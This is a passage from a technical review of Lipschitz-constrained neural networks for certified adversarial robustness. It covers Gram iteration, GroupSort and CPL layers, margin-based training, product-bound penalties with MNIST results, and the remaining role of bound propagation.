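Even a built-in constant depends on correct code. Tobler and colleagues found flaws in the reference implementation of GloRo, a method for training certifiable networks. In one demonstration, the flawed program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. Power iteration, which can underestimate a layer's norm, adds another risk. Gram iteration avoids it by repeatedly squaring WᵀW and using

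‖W‖₂ ≤ ‖(WᵀW)^m‖_F^(1/(2m)),

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The right side approaches the norm from above. For a 100 × 100 matrix and m = 32, which takes five squarings, it is at most 4% too high.

### Why sorting suits these layers better than ReLU

An orthogonal layer preserves length, but a ReLU can lose it. The absolute value function shows the effect. It has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as

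|x| = relu(x) + relu(−x).

The weights are a column (1, −1) and a row (1, 1), each with Euclidean norm √2, so the product bound is 2. If we scale both to norm 1, the network computes |x|/2.

A network with GroupSort can compute |x| with an exact product bound. The first layer turns x into (x, −x)/√2. GroupSort sorts the two values in descending order, which gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and multiplying by the row (1, −1)/√2 gives |x|. Both weight matrices have norm 1, so the product bound is 1, which is the Lipschitz constant of |x|.

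The advantage also holds for deep networks. Sorting only reorders its inputs, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which is orthogonal. If no layer is wider than the one before and each weight matrix has perpendicular rows of length 1, then the network's Jacobian J satisfies JJᵀ = I wherever it exists. The Euclidean norm of J is therefore exactly 1 at those inputs. The product bound is also 1, so it is tight even on a tiny region.

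ReLUs can also work if the layer keeps a copy of its input. A residual layer known as CPL computes

x − (2/‖W‖₂²) Wᵀ relu(Wx + b).

The residual layer x − (2/‖W‖₂²) Wᵀ relu(Wx + b) has Jacobian I − (2/‖W‖₂²) WᵀDW, where D is a diagonal matrix whose entries are 0 or 1. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖₂², so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1, and the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. For example, with a single input, W = −1 and b = 0, the layer computes x + 2 relu(−x), which is |x|. The general bound for a residual block x + φ(x) is 1 + Lip(φ), which is 3 here because φ(x) = 2 relu(−x) has Lipschitz constant 2.

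### Training for large margins

A constant of 1 is useless if the margins are tiny. When a network's Euclidean constant is 1, the difference between two of its scores has a constant of at most √2, so the certified distance is the margin divided by √2. Training therefore has to enlarge the margins. A simple loss function for a target distance ε is

max(√2 ε − margin, 0),

where the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The loss reaches zero once the certificate covers ε. GloRo instead adds an extra class, whose score is the highest rival score plus √2 ε times the network's Lipschitz bound. An image has a certificate at ε exactly when the extra class does not win.

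For one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary 56-layer network with one whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The ordinary network has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The constrained network has a certified distance of about 0.24.

### Penalising the product bound

Kuang and colleagues do not fix the norms in advance. They minimise

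training loss + λ ‖W_n‖ × ... × ‖W_1‖,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This can work because many different sets of weights compute the same function, and their product bounds differ. In the example network, we can replace relu(2a − 2b + 0.5) with 2 relu(a − b + 0.25). The largest row sums of the three weight matrices are then 1, 2 and 3, so the bound falls from 8 to 6. No other rescaling of the neurons gives a smaller one.

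Kuang and colleagues searched for the best rescaling of a trained ReLU network for MNIST with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The search took 31 seconds and lowered the product bound from 26.78 to 21.94. ECLipsE, the semidefinite method that works layer by layer, took almost five minutes and gave a bound of 17.88. Rescaling achieved just over half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time.

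The penalty can tighten the bound further because it can change the weights in other ways. Suppose one linear layer scales two directions by 2 and ½, and the next scales them by ½ and 2. Together they compute the identity, but the product bound is 4. Two identity layers compute the same function with a bound of 1. The penalty depends only on each matrix's largest singular value, so training can raise the smaller ones without increasing the penalty. In the penalised networks, each matrix's singular values cluster near the largest, so the matrix is roughly a multiple of an orthogonal one.

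Kuang and colleagues also replace each ReLU with a pair of activations, cos(z) and sin(z). The squares of their slopes, −sin(z) and cos(z), add up to 1, so the activation's Jacobian preserves the length of every vector. For networks with one hidden layer that is as wide as the input, they prove that the product bound is at most √2 κ times the true Lipschitz constant, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the first weight matrix, which must have full rank.

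For deeper networks they have no such theorem, so they search for a lower bound. An optimiser starts from pairs of training images and looks for the pair with the steepest slope between them. They report the best of 20 runs. The table shows the results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. Its last two columns concern changes of Euclidean length up to ½ on normalised images.

| Training | Product bound | Steepest slope found | Test error | Error under attack | Images without a certificate |
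|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 187.32 | 58.99 | 1.70% | 13.0% | 100% |
| Penalty | 5.69 | 5.18 | 1.41% | 4.9% | 31.6% |

The penalised network's true Lipschitz constant lies between 5.18 and the product bound of 5.69, so that bound is at most 10% too high. The unpenalised network's true constant is at least 58.99, which is more than 10 times as large.

The penalty matters more for tightness than the use of the absolute value as the activation. Penalised ReLU networks had a product bound of 6.37 and a steepest slope of 5.88, a gap of only 8%, compared with 2% for the absolute value. However, 46% of the images had no certificate at a distance of ½ with ReLU, compared with 22% with the absolute value.

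Xu and Sivaranjani's MNIST network, trained with a penalty on large Jacobians, is about as robust against attacks as this one. Their error rates differ by at most about one percentage point at each distance tested. But the best local bound for Xu and Sivaranjani's network on a ball of radius ½ was 59.96, while this network has a bound of 5.69 that holds for all inputs. Much of the benefit of penalising the product bound may therefore be that it makes robustness easier to prove.

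A penalty does not keep the bound below a chosen value. In further experiments, Kuang and colleagues set a target and, every 200 steps, multiplied the penalty's strength by the ratio of the current bound to the target. They tried ten targets between 10 and 100. Only one final network missed its target, by 0.23%.

### What the constraints cost

Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant excludes every steeper function, and a poor design also excludes some functions within the limit. For example, networks with ReLU layers of norm 1 cannot represent |x|. Theorems partly resolve the second problem. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved in 2019 that GroupSort networks with suitably limited weights can approximate every function with one output and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 arbitrarily closely on a bounded closed region. Their proof uses the maximum norm, and Brau and colleagues note that it does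 not transfer directly to the Euclidean norm. In 2025, Murari and colleagues proved a similar result for residual ReLU networks. As far as Brau and colleagues know, the question is still open for functions with several outputs, such as the scores of a classifier. The theorems also don't limit the size of the network needed or show that training will find the right weights.

The penalty's effect on accuracy depends on the norm and the data. In the Euclidean experiment on MNIST, it raised test accuracy from 98.30% to 98.59%. In the maximum norm, it lowered accuracy from 98.26% to 98.11%. Kuang and colleagues also compared two ways of enforcing a Euclidean bound of 0.1. Absolute-value networks with a limited product bound reached 98.46%, while ReLU networks with a limit based on semidefinite programming reached 97.78%. They conclude that the semidefinite constraint is more restrictive, but the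 different activations could also explain the gap in accuracy.

MNIST is easy, so these results are weak evidence about harder images. According to Brau and colleagues, loss settings that favour certificates at larger distances reduce ordinary accuracy more. Extra training data recovers some of the lost accuracy. Adding images from a generative model has raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the training set adds about 5 points, so further gains soon require very large data sets.

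Robust training without a Lipschitz constraint also takes a lot of computation. The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resists known attacks on 74% of test images, with no guarantee against other attacks. Its training used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

### What is left for bound propagation

Bound propagation is still needed for networks already trained without these constraints. It is also relevant to transformers, where building in a Lipschitz constant has had little success. Replacing the dot products in attention with negative squared distances makes the Lipschitz constant finite, but the bound gets worse as the sequence grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified distances comparable to those of convolutional networks.

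How much the bounds for a constrained network can improve depends on its design. If the Jacobian norm is exactly 1 everywhere, as with orthogonal layers and sorting, no valid bound on that norm can be below 1. Direct bounds on the margin could still certify larger distances, because the gradient can change direction from point to point. Networks whose layers only keep the norm below 1, or that were trained with a penalty, may be much flatter around a particular image than at their steepest point, so local bounds could be lower there.

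Such local methods could certify more images for the penalised MNIST network. Its global bound is nearly exact, but at a distance of ½, 31.6% of the images have no certificate, while the attack caused errors on only 4.9%. The remaining 26.7% of the images may be safe, or the attack may have missed adversarial examples.

The gap is wider in the maximum norm, where the penalty lowered the product bound from about 36,000 to 150. The steepest slope found was 46, so the bound may still be 3.3 times too high. With changes of up to 1/32 in each normalised pixel value, the attack caused errors on 3% of the images, while 81% had no certificate. For small networks, exact algorithms such as ExLipBaB can measure how much of such a gap comes from looseness in the bound.
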